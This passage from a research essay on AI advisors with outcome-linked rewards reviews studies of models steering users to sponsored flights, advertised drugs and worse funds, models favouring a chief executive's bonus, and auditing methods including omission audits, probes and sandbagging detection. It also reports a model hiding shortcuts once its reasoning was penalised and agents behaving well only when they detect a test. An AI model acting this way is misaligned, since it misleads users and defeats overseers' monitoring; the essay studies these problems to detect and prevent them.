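where x is the true figure, w is the figure the user wants and p is the figure the user believes. If raising all three by 10 points would raise the advice by 10 points, then a, b and c must add up to 1. The researcher can measure b and c by changing the user's messages, and then calculate a. If the advice rises by 3 points when the user wants a figure 10 points higher, and by 2 points when the user believes a figure 10 points higher, then b is 0.3, c is 0.2 and a is 0.5. The advice therefore moves only half as much as the facts.

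The calculation assumes that a, b and c add up to 1. If the AI also pulls every answer towards a safe middle figure, they add up to less than 1, and the calculation overstates how far the advice responds to facts. The researcher also has to change wishes and beliefs separately. The audit of ChatGPT and Grok in *AI Pandering* (2026) uses language models that pose as users with different political views. Changing the persona probably changes both wishes and beliefs, so the audit could detect that the answers differ without measuring how much they depend on the facts.

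### When premise 3 fails

Premise 3 was that the rewarded outcome and the decision-maker's interest sometimes differ. It fails if the reward reflects everything the decision-maker values, including the effort and expense of investigating, later harms and missed opportunities, and if the advisor can't raise the reward merely by changing how the decision-maker feels about the result. The argument then fails too, because the advisor can't gain by making the decision-maker worse off. The advisor may still withhold facts, but only when this improves the decision-maker's overall result.

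Frequent decisions with quick, measurable results come closest to meeting these conditions, so choosing a delivery route is a better candidate than choosing a career. Even a small mismatch can matter. In the cheap-talk example, a bias of 0.05 limited the advisor to three distinct reports.

Training may not produce honesty even when honesty earns more reward. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that interprets its rewards through a mistaken model of the world. With a correct model, the agent would settle on honesty whenever honesty earned reward more often than flattery. With the mistaken model, honesty is the only stable outcome if it earns reward more than half the time and flattery earns it less than half the time. So flattery could persist if honest advice succeeds 90% of the time and flattery 70%. This might happen when decisions are easy and most people do well whatever the advisor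 tells them.

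## AI advisors with a commercial interest, and the people they advise

Premise 5 was that the decision-maker does not fully correct for the tilt in the advisor's report. Two large experiments test this by having people choose a product with help from an AI that favours one option, and other studies examine what models tell users when a sponsor stands to gain. In all of them, the conflict of interest came from instructions or inserted advertisements, not from training, so they can't show what a model would learn from an outcome-linked reward. The results still bear on premise 5, because the decision-maker has to correct for the tilt whatever caused it.

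### When the sponsor's flight costs more

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models advise customers of a flight-booking website. The instructions asked each model to favour three sponsoring airlines, for example by guiding customers towards their flights. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost between 1.7 and 3 times as much as the other and was otherwise similar. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time.

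A model that does this is partly following the website's instructions. The researchers' other tests are more revealing because they show what models do beyond their instructions. In one, the customer has already asked to book the cheaper flight. In another, the model is allowed to promote a sponsor only when it believes this is necessary for the user's benefit. Together, the tests cover seven ways a sponsor's interest could affect a reply.

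| What the model might do | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Recommend a dearer sponsored flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| Bring up a sponsored flight when the customer has asked for another | 100% of replies for Grok 4.1 Fast, at least 81% for GPT-5.1 |
| Describe that flight more favourably than the one requested | At least 93% for Grok 4.1 Fast, at most 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
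| Leave out its price | 21% on average, mostly older or weaker models |
| Leave out that its airline is a sponsor | 65% on average |
| Suggest a sponsored study service after solving the user's maths problem | 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 0% for GPT-5.1 |
| Suggest a sponsored payday lender to someone short of money | At least 60% for nine of ten models, at most 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 |

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the flight replies for false statements and found none about prices, flight times or stopovers. The replies' faults were omission and framing. Claude Opus 4.5 always gave the price and hardly ever described the sponsored flight in flattering terms, but at least 95% of its replies that mentioned the flight left out the sponsorship. It may not have been trying to hide anything, since nobody had asked the models to tell customers about the sponsors, but customers still lacked the one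 fact that would have given them reason to discount the advice.

The size of the sponsor's payment mattered less than the formal models would suggest. Wu and colleagues told the AI models that the website would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on sponsored tickets. The customer's wealth affected the recommendations more consistently than the commission did. This may be partly because many of the AI models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. But they also seem to have been following an instruction more than responding to a reward. If a developer trained a model on commission income, a larger commission would bring a larger reward, so the bias would be more likely to grow with the commission.

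The models also treated better-off and worse-off customers differently. When the customer was worse off, such as a warehouse worker with a family emergency, only eight of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The better-off customers were surgeons or executives, often flying out for a concert or a holiday, so the difference may reflect income, the reason for travelling, or both. Reasoning before answering raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to better-off customers by 17.5 percentage points. The rate for worse-off customers fell by 9 points, which was within the margin of error.

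An instruction to act only in the customer's interest made most of the models that received it more helpful to the customer. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often after almost any instruction about whose interests to serve, including this one, often more than 90% of the time.

### An advertisement without an instruction

In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues tested whether an advertisement could change a model's advice even if nobody asked the model to favour anything. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, and in some runs they placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and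 47.6% with it.

The effect varied widely around the average. In the main experiment, the models chose among four drugs, and in four combinations the advertisement raised the advertised drug's share of choices from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure (Jeannot, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*). The effect exceeded 20 percentage points for Google's models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect.

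These models had no stake in the choice. The advertisement gave them favourable information about one drug and none about its rivals, and they seem to have reproduced that imbalance in their answers. When they explained their choice in their own words, responses that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, while other responses repeated 19.4%. So an advisor whose reward is perfectly aligned with the user's interest can still give a biased report if somebody else selects what it reads.

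A doctor who knew about the advertisement could discount the recommendation, but only 29.9% of the free-text responses mentioned the advertisement. Its influence is hard to detect from the answer alone, because it mostly shifted recommendations among appropriate treatments. It didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs, which limits the harm to patients. The researchers did not test whether the models' answers changed what anyone prescribed or took.

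### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people correct for such advice. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and could search a catalogue of 5,495 books. A program randomly picked a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as suitable as the others.

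In the two simplest versions, the sponsored books' only advantage was appearing first. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In one of these, they also warned participants and labeled the books "Sponsored", and in another they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
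|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books that people named as promoted were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

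Users of the neutral chatbot picked a sponsored book roughly a quarter of the time, which is about the rate expected of shoppers who saw through the sales talk. Users of the persuasive chatbot picked one more than twice as often, and the result was similar for all five models. Only 22.3% of them said they had noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious in the first place.

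The chatbots rarely made outright false claims, which were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common in the sponsored books' descriptions, which were also 67 words longer on average. Descriptions of the other books were more likely to include caveats (by 55 points) or to be flat and perfunctory (by 42 points).

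These last two habits were the best predictors of a sponsored choice, ahead of any form of praise. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics and may have adapted them to the person. Nearly every sponsored book also got superlatives, so the data are weak evidence on whether superlatives helped. Still, the result suggests that readers who watch only for exaggerated praise will miss much of the influence, since some of it lies in what the advisor writes about the alternatives.

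The experiment shows that people failed to correct for the bias toward sponsored books, but it doesn't show that this made their decisions worse. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive versions and by 1.2 points with the search page. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. The chatbot may have led them to books they liked, or its description may still have influenced their opinion of a book they hadn't read.

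### A fund that is always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoid this difficulty by giving people a choice with a right answer. Each participant decided how much to pay into an index fund in each of six periods, up to 100 units, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A takes 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B takes 6 units and 3%.

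Suppose someone pays in 100 units each period. With A, the final value is (100 − 2) × 0.91, or 89.18, times a factor that depends only on the index. With B, it is (100 − 6) × 0.97, or 91.18, times the same factor, so B is better however the index performs. With payments of 45 units, the figures are 39.13 for A and 37.83 for B, so A is better. B overtakes A when payments reach between 66 and 67 units.

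Some participants chose without advice. Others had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini that had been given the fees and the amount invested and instructed to promote one randomly chosen provider. A third group knew that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, representing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. The rest talked to a human advisor who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. Some of these advisors were ordinary participants, and others said they worked as financial advisors.

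| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial advisor on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Whether the chatbot helped or harmed its users thus depended on its instructions. If it promotes the better fund half the time, its users choose that fund about 61% of the time, slightly less often than people without advice.

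GPT-5 mini gave bad advice even though it could work out which provider was better. When the researchers asked it neutrally which provider was better for each of 1,000 random investment amounts, it answered correctly 99% of the time. Like the shop assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, it could have told the investors what they needed to know.

The advice also misled people who would otherwise have chosen well. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund unaided, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of this group may have been relying on a simple rule, such as picking the lower management fee, which happens to be right for large investments, and without a firmer reason for their choice they might have been easy to talk out of it.

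At 100 units a period, choosing the worse fund cost an investor only about 6 pence on average, which may have made people more willing to trust the chatbot. Real savers have far more to lose and might check more carefully, though Greubel and colleagues cite several studies in which real investors bought funds plainly worse than cheaper equivalents.

### Why the chatbot outperformed people on commission

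The bank's chatbot moved choices further than ordinary people did, whether it was promoting the better fund or the worse one. Some people's reluctance to push a fund they knew to be worse may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because human advisors were also less effective when their commission depended on the better fund. Financial advisors came closer to matching the chatbots, and the difference was not statistically significant when the promoted fund was the worse one. But only 200 investors consulted financial advisors, so the comparison is rough.

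Chatbots' and people's conversations had about the same number of messages, and both kinds of advisor gave clear recommendations at similar rates. Chatbots referred to the fees in 90.8% of conversations and people in 80.5%, but differences in their arguments didn't explain the gap in success. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation for persuasiveness without telling it who the advisor was. Chatbots averaged 6.22 out of 9 and people 4.73. Allowing for this rating reduced the difference in success from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, although 6.3 points remained when the researchers also allowed for features of the language. The chatbot was also GPT-5 mini, and a model may rate text highly because it resembles its own, so the ratings don't establish what made the advice persuasive.

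### Does disclosure protect people?

Telling people about the advisor's interest made no significant difference in the fund experiment. The gap between promoting the better and the worse fund was 52.8 percentage points for the neutral chatbot and 54.8 for the bank's. If people followed biased advice because they didn't know about the advisor's interest, telling them should have helped.

Investors learned from the disclosure that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which provider would trigger it. In the cheap-talk model, the board knows the size and direction of the bias, so it can correct for it. These investors couldn't, and could only have relied less on the advice and more on their own arithmetic.

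The labels in the book experiment did show the direction of the chatbot's bias, since they marked the products it was promoting. The share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels might help a little. The two groups also took part in separate studies about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison weaker than if they had been recruited together. Even with labels, more than half of the shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with the roughly 20% expected from random choice.

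Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't use it to judge what the chatbot said. The useful response was to distrust the chatbot's comparisons, including the faults it found with unlabelled books. Avoiding labelled books would not have helped, because a sponsored book was as likely to be good as any other. When the researchers later explained the experiment, people who had seen the labels lost interest in their books about as often as people who hadn't, so the explanation seems to have told them something the labels had not.

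Disclosure can also change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisors who had seen it more closely. When advisors earned more for higher estimates, disclosing this made them exaggerate more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Advisors may feel freer to exaggerate once the other person has been warned, or may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. The same researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports an experiment in which disclosure neither hurt nor helped.

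The labels had little such effect on the chatbots in the book experiment. The chatbots used almost the same tactics with and without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. An instructed model has no obvious reason to exaggerate more after a disclosure, but a trained one might learn to if the shoppers in its training discounted praise for labelled products, because stronger praise would then earn more reward. Exaggeration grows in a similar way in Kartik and colleagues' theoretical model when fewer readers are credulous.

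Disclosure might do more good by discouraging conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisors who could refuse a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. For an AI advisor, the company that sets the reward or sells the advertising makes this choice.

### How much hidden persuasion achieves

Persuasion can become less effective when a chatbot tries to hide it. Asking the book chatbot to hide its intent cut the share of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%, because the chatbot favored sponsored books less. Flat descriptions were only 8 percentage points more common for other books than for sponsored ones, down from 42, and the gap in arguments tailored to the shopper fell by about half. People still chose sponsored books about 14 percentage points more often than with a chatbot that only listed those books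 first, and only 14.6% noticed any bias.

Rewarding an AI advisor for sales would favour whichever approach sold more, which would not necessarily be the covert version. In this experiment, the more obvious version sold more, and more than three-quarters of shoppers still failed to notice it. Training would favour subtlety only if being noticed reduced sales, for instance because suspicious customers left.

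In the book and fund experiments, people chose between products they probably had no firm opinion about. People with settled views and other sources of information might be harder to sway. The results therefore support premise 5 more strongly for purchases and similar choices than for long-held beliefs.

Experience could still make buyers more sceptical. Both experiments involved a single choice, whereas players in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure game became more suspicious of silence after repeated feedback. A reader who gets several dull books from the same chatbot might learn to trust its recommendations less, but someone who sets up one savings plan and doesn't look at it for 30 years has no chance to learn this way.

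## Detecting selective reporting

A report that gives the 12% rise in bookings at the first branch but leaves out the lost bookings at the second would pass a fact-check. To find the omission, an auditor has to compare the report with what the advisor could have written instead. Readers' suspicions are a poor guide, since fewer than a quarter of users of the persuasive book chatbot noticed any bias.

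### Same facts, opposite incentives

In an incentive-flip test, an auditor gives an advisor the same facts several times and changes only who gains from the decision. One prompt might mention a bonus for launching the booking system, and another a bonus for rejecting it. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the auditor repeats each version many times and compares the averages.

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) ran a test of this kind on eight models from different developers. Each model advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending, such as a $75,000 research budget. It also saw a document showing that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to reach the target in half the trials and $30,000 short in the other half, where a cut could secure the bonus. The researchers also varied whom the model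 reported to, while keeping the evidence about the investment the same.

Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at stake. Part of that increase could be a reasonable response to weak income. Models that reported to an outside auditor also cut more, by 4.3 points. Only the remaining 3.8 points are evidence of loyalty to the chief executive, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The bonus made no detectable difference to decisions about buying equipment, which doesn't affect operating income.

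A follow-up with four of the models comes closer to changing the incentive alone. The model always reported to the chief executive, and the researchers changed only who would receive the bonus. The shortfall raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

The size of the recommended cuts gave another clue. Funding the research at $45,000 instead of $75,000 saves exactly the missing $30,000. With the bonus at stake, 9.7% of research recommendations to the chief executive fell between $40,000 and $50,000, compared with 2.2% when the company was on course anyway. The project's merits don't explain the difference. Only five of the eight models, however, made clearly larger cuts for the chief executive when the bonus was at stake.

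### Comparing copies trained on different rewards

An incentive-flip test can miss a bias that a model learned in training. Suppose an advisor has learned to overstate every project's value by t. It also adds s if the prompt mentions a gain from launching and subtracts s if the prompt mentions a gain from rejecting. Its two reports then overstate the value by t + s and t − s. The test measures only the difference between them, 2s, so an advisor with s = 0 would pass however large t is.

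If a prompt causes an advisor's bias, a different prompt can also remove it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a 30-token request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all 12 models tested, except when the products were harmful. This doesn't show that the same request would remove a bias that thousands of rewarded sales had reinforced.

To measure the effect of the reward, a developer could train copies of one model, rewarding some for launches, some for rejections and some for accurate forecasts, then give them all the same projects and neutral instructions. If the copies rewarded for launches describe the projects more favourably than those rewarded for rejections, the reward is the likely cause, even if no prompt mentions an incentive.

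Training one copy of the model for each reward may not be enough to detect selective reporting. In Feng and colleagues' 20 repeated training runs, the final share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. If such results roughly follow a bell curve, two copies trained in the same way would differ by about 19 percentage points on average. Even with ten copies for each reward, the gap between the two groups' averages would have to exceed about 16 points to stand out clearly from chance. The reward in that experiment did not directly affect admissions, and the spread might be smaller for behaviour that the reward does directly affect.

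Outside auditors can't usually run this comparison. They can compare successive public versions of a model, but those versions differ in much more than their reward.

The trained copies might also behave differently when they recognise a test. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that an agent that can tell safety training from ordinary task training can learn to respect the rules only during safety training. A prompt that pairs a simple case with a conspicuous bonus may look like a test, so an auditor would do better to use cases that resemble the advisor's normal work.

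### Counting what a report leaves out

In an omission audit, the auditor uses the sources to list the facts that matter to the decision, preferably before seeing the advisor's report, and marks each as favourable or adverse to the rewarded decision. The auditor then checks which facts the report mentions and compares the share of favourable facts mentioned with the share of adverse facts mentioned.

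Suppose an advisor mentions 80% of 200 favourable facts and 60% of 200 adverse ones. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.045.

The gap of 0.20 is about 4.5 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the advisor had mentioned 75% of the adverse facts, the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors. An audit of this size would usually miss a gap that small.

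To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

facts of each kind, where p₁ and p₂ are the two mention rates.

| Favourable facts mentioned | Adverse facts mentioned | Facts of each kind needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% | 78% | 6,500 |

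These figures assume the facts are independent. Facts from one report share its limited space and its slant, so 200 facts from ten reports provide less information than 200 facts from 200 reports. If each report supplies ten facts of each kind, and their correlation is 0.1, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many facts. For the third row of the table, the auditor then needs about 2,070 facts of each kind.

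A gap in mention rates also doesn't prove bias, because the favourable facts might be more important. To check for this, the auditor can give the same sources to a copy of the advisor trained only for accuracy. Suppose that copy mentions 78% of the favourable facts and 74% of the adverse ones. Its gap is 4 points and the rewarded advisor's is 20, so the reward accounts for about 16 points. If each is tested on 200 favourable and 200 adverse facts, that 16-point difference is 2.6 standard errors.

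Mention rates don't capture framing, such as the reordering of facts that *JANUS* found. An advisor that moves a bad result from the summary to an appendix, or changes "8% of bookings" to "some bookings", has still mentioned the result. An auditor can therefore also record where each fact appears and how precisely the report states it.

The list should also start from everything the company holds, not just the files the advisor opened. Otherwise the audit won't catch an advisor that failed to investigate. If the advisor chose an easy trial, even a complete list can't show the results a harder one would have produced.

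### Who decides what is material

An auditor can make an advisor look fair or biased by choosing which facts to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two AI models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models that followed a written rubric reached 0.66. The second comparison used a different pair of models and more details, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

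Experts' reports can also omit facts, so they are an unreliable standard for detecting selective reporting. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection over half of all discrepancies were missing facts. The researchers built their lists of facts from the transcripts rather than the notes.

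Another possible rule, calling a fact material if it would change the decision, works badly when an advisor leaves out many small facts. Suppose a report leads the board to give a project a 0.7 chance of success, and each of four omitted facts would multiply the odds of success by 0.8. Any one of them would lower the estimate only to 0.65, and the board would still launch the project, but all four would lower it to 0.49, and the board would reject it. An auditor who tested the facts one at a time would call every one immaterial.

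A checklist can help auditors find missing facts that nobody thought to look for. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) groups omissions in news stories into eight types, including missing comparisons, consequences and points of view. For the booking system, checking for missing comparisons might prompt the auditor to ask how many bookings the old system lost. But which types to suspect depends on what the writer gains. In that study, misinformation was less likely than real news to play down risks, presumably because alarm attracts readers. An advisor rewarded for launches, however, would gain by playing risks down.

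### How well models detect omissions

Checking thousands of facts by hand is slow, so auditors will want to use another model as a judge. Fox and colleagues tested this on notes that AI software writes after listening to medical consultations. They copied complete notes and put one fault in each copy by removing, adding or altering a fact. A judge model read the transcript and scored each note separately, and the researchers checked whether the faulty copy scored lower than the original.

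Across eight judge designs, the faulty note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, counting each tie as half. When it left out a fact, it scored lower in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes changed how often the judges raised an alarm but hardly improved their ability to tell complete notes from incomplete ones. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

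The judges probably struggled because a missing fact leaves no text to examine. Results improved when the researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note. One version, which checked each fact separately, caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another version, which did everything in one step and cost less to run, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both tended to miss a deletion when the note restated the fact elsewhere.

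These rates are too low to rely on for individual reports. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reports leave out something important. The first version would flag about 25 of those 100, along with 24 complete reports, and the second would flag about 37, along with 56 complete reports.

The same method can still be useful for measuring bias across many reports. Suppose a checker overlooks 40% of omissions and wrongly marks 5% of mentioned facts as missing. Mention rates of 80% and 60% would then appear as 84% and 73%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 11. The audit would need more cases to detect the smaller gap, but the checker's errors wouldn't create a gap where none existed. This holds only if the checker has the same error rates for favourable and adverse facts, which is doubtful if it is a copy of the advisor and shares its biases.

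*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares readers' impressions instead of counting facts. It studies news previews, each an accurate headline and picture that might still mislead anyone who didn't read the article. A model describes what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the full article, then judges whether the two conclusions differ substantially. The same method could detect misleading framing as well as omission in an advisor's report. If readers of the report put a project's chance of success at 55%, and readers of the full record put it at 40%, the report is too favourable, whether framing or omission caused the difference.

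Models had mixed success at detecting misleading previews. Without special training, a version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters caught 42% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the fair previews. A version with 235 billion parameters caught 76% and wrongly flagged 4%. Versions that reasoned before answering wrongly flagged many more fair previews, 32% for the small model and 19% for the large one. With reasoning, the small model also caught more misleading previews (71%), but the large one did not. Two other AI models supplied the answers treated as correct, and human annotators agreed with more than 94% of those answers.

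### Checking advice against results

An auditor can also compare outcomes after a rewarded advisor's recommendations with outcomes after an independent advisor's, as Michaely and Womack did with underwriters' analysts. This requires no list of facts and can reveal harm from omissions, framing or badly chosen trials, but it doesn't show which of these caused the harm.

The two advisors may see different cases, which can make a fair advisor look biased. Suppose each recommends 100 projects, as follows.

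| Advisor | Risky projects that succeeded | Routine projects that succeeded | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for launches | 40 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 56% |
| Independent | 10 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 74% |

The rewarded advisor seems to do 18 points worse overall, but only because more of its projects were risky. Both advisors have a 50% success rate on risky projects and 80% on routine ones. An auditor can adjust for this difference only if the records show which projects were risky. With human advisors, the auditor often has to settle for such an adjustment. Two AI advisors can both assess every project at little extra cost, so the auditor can examine the projects on which they disagree.

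Suppose both advisors recommend the same 300 projects, of which 210 succeed, and the rewarded advisor alone recommends 60 more, of which 21 succeed. Only 35% of the extra projects succeed, so if each success is worth 1 to the company and each failure costs 1, launching them loses it 18. The rewarded advisor's overall success rate is still 64%, not alarmingly below the other's 70%, because the average includes the 300 sound recommendations they share.

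The auditor can learn how the 60 extra projects would have turned out only if somebody launches them. A company that follows the independent advisor would have to launch a random few, which always adds expense. It could instead use past projects with known results, but these would have to be more recent than the models' training data so that the models can't recall what happened. The company's earlier choices would also still determine which projects have results.

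Poor results may also reflect a lack of skill. An unskilled advisor would likely reject some good projects as well as recommend bad ones, while an advisor rewarded for launches would likely err mostly by recommending bad ones. For questions with no later result to check, such as the effect of a minimum-wage rise, an auditor would need a method like Egorov and Sonin's, which varies what users say they want and believe.

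### Looking inside the model

Developers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its reports. Researchers test how well this works by training models to have a secret habit or aim and checking whether an auditor can find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, all also trained not to confess, and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools.

The agent did best with tools that only sent the model questions and read its answers, particularly when other models helped write varied questions. Tools that examined the model's internal activity sometimes helped. Some tools worked well when researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent, perhaps because it also had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

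In *AuditBench*, habits that models learned from documents describing them were also easier to find than habits learned from examples of the behaviour. Outcome-linked reward is more like training on examples, because it reinforces the model's own replies and no document describes the resulting habit. This comparison is only suggestive, since *AuditBench* didn't study models rewarded for sales or launches.

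A probe is a more direct way to read a model's internal activity. It is usually a small classifier that multiplies numbers inside the network by learned weights as the model writes, then adds up the results. A total above some threshold counts as a sign of deception. To learn the weights, researchers need correctly labelled examples of honest and deceptive behaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows why probe results call for caution. One team prepared ten models, and another tried to identify which were deliberately performing below their ability. Probes and some other internal methods showed promise, but only in analysis after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. Knowing the answers makes it easier to choose a method that happens to work on those models. Ten models and one team of auditors were also too few to give a reliable detection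 rate. The paper concluded that people were still better than automated agents at detecting sandbagging.

Selective reporting would be harder for a probe to detect than lying. An honest advisor with 1,000 test results and room for ten also leaves out 990, so the probe has to distinguish omissions that serve the reward from those that save space. A developer might get examples for training the probe by training two copies of the advisor on different rewards, then collecting facts that one copy mentions and the other knows but leaves out. A deception probe may still find nothing if training has made the advisor sincerely too optimistic, because the advisor isn't hiding what it believes.

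### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can compare this reasoning with the report. In one of So and Imas's trials, a model calculated that ending the research would secure the bonus, then wrote that the bonus shouldn't be the main reason for the decision. Its explanation to the chief executive recommended ending the research because of staffing problems and near-term returns, and didn't mention the bonus. So and Imas don't treat the difference as proof of concealment, since the explanation was much shorter than the reasoning and had a different purpose.

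The model's reasoning can also be slanted the same way as its report. Baum argues that optimising for reward can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning. Arguments that lead the model to recommend a launch tend to precede a reward for launching, so training makes them more common. An auditor would then find a sincere-looking case for the rewarded decision and no sign of a plan to mislead, as Williams and colleagues did when their therapist chatbot defended its harmful advice.

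Penalising suspicious reasoning can make it less useful as evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of its answers that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

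If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. An auditor who only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. The run wasn't part of any model Google released, and it involved shortcuts on tasks, not biased advice. But a developer that penalised an advisor for writing about its commission could plausibly get the same result, with the advisor still favouring whatever earns the commission but no longer mentioning it.

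Reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Better basic training improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning could improve the second. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* concluded from pre-release tests that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do.

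## Preventing selective reporting

Auditors miss many omissions and often find the rest only after somebody has acted on the report. A developer can instead try to keep the advisor from learning to leave things out. The most direct way is to stop the reader's decision from affecting the advisor's reward. A developer that can't or won't do this still has weaker options that act on the report, the reader or the evidence.

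### Rewarding good matches but not persuasion

A shop that dropped sales from its assistant's reward would lose useful information, because sales partly reflect which products suit people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose keeping the outcome in the reward but removing any part that comes from changing something the system shouldn't manipulate. They call such things, which include a person's political beliefs, "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit. The developer estimates how the delicate thing would have developed if the system had taken some default action, then scores the system's actual action as if the delicate thing had developed that way.

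In a simple illustration of path-specific objectives, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. With a path-specific objective, training scores the short route as if the person were still there. Pushing the person then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long route.

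For a shop assistant, the delicate thing is what the customer believes about the sofas. The default could be a neutral description.

| Assistant's reply | Customers who buy after this reply | Customers who would buy that sofa after a neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa A, glowing description | 50% | 30% |
| Sofa A, neutral description | 30% | 30% |
| Sofa B, glowing description | 45% | 40% |
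| Sofa B, neutral description | 40% | 40% |

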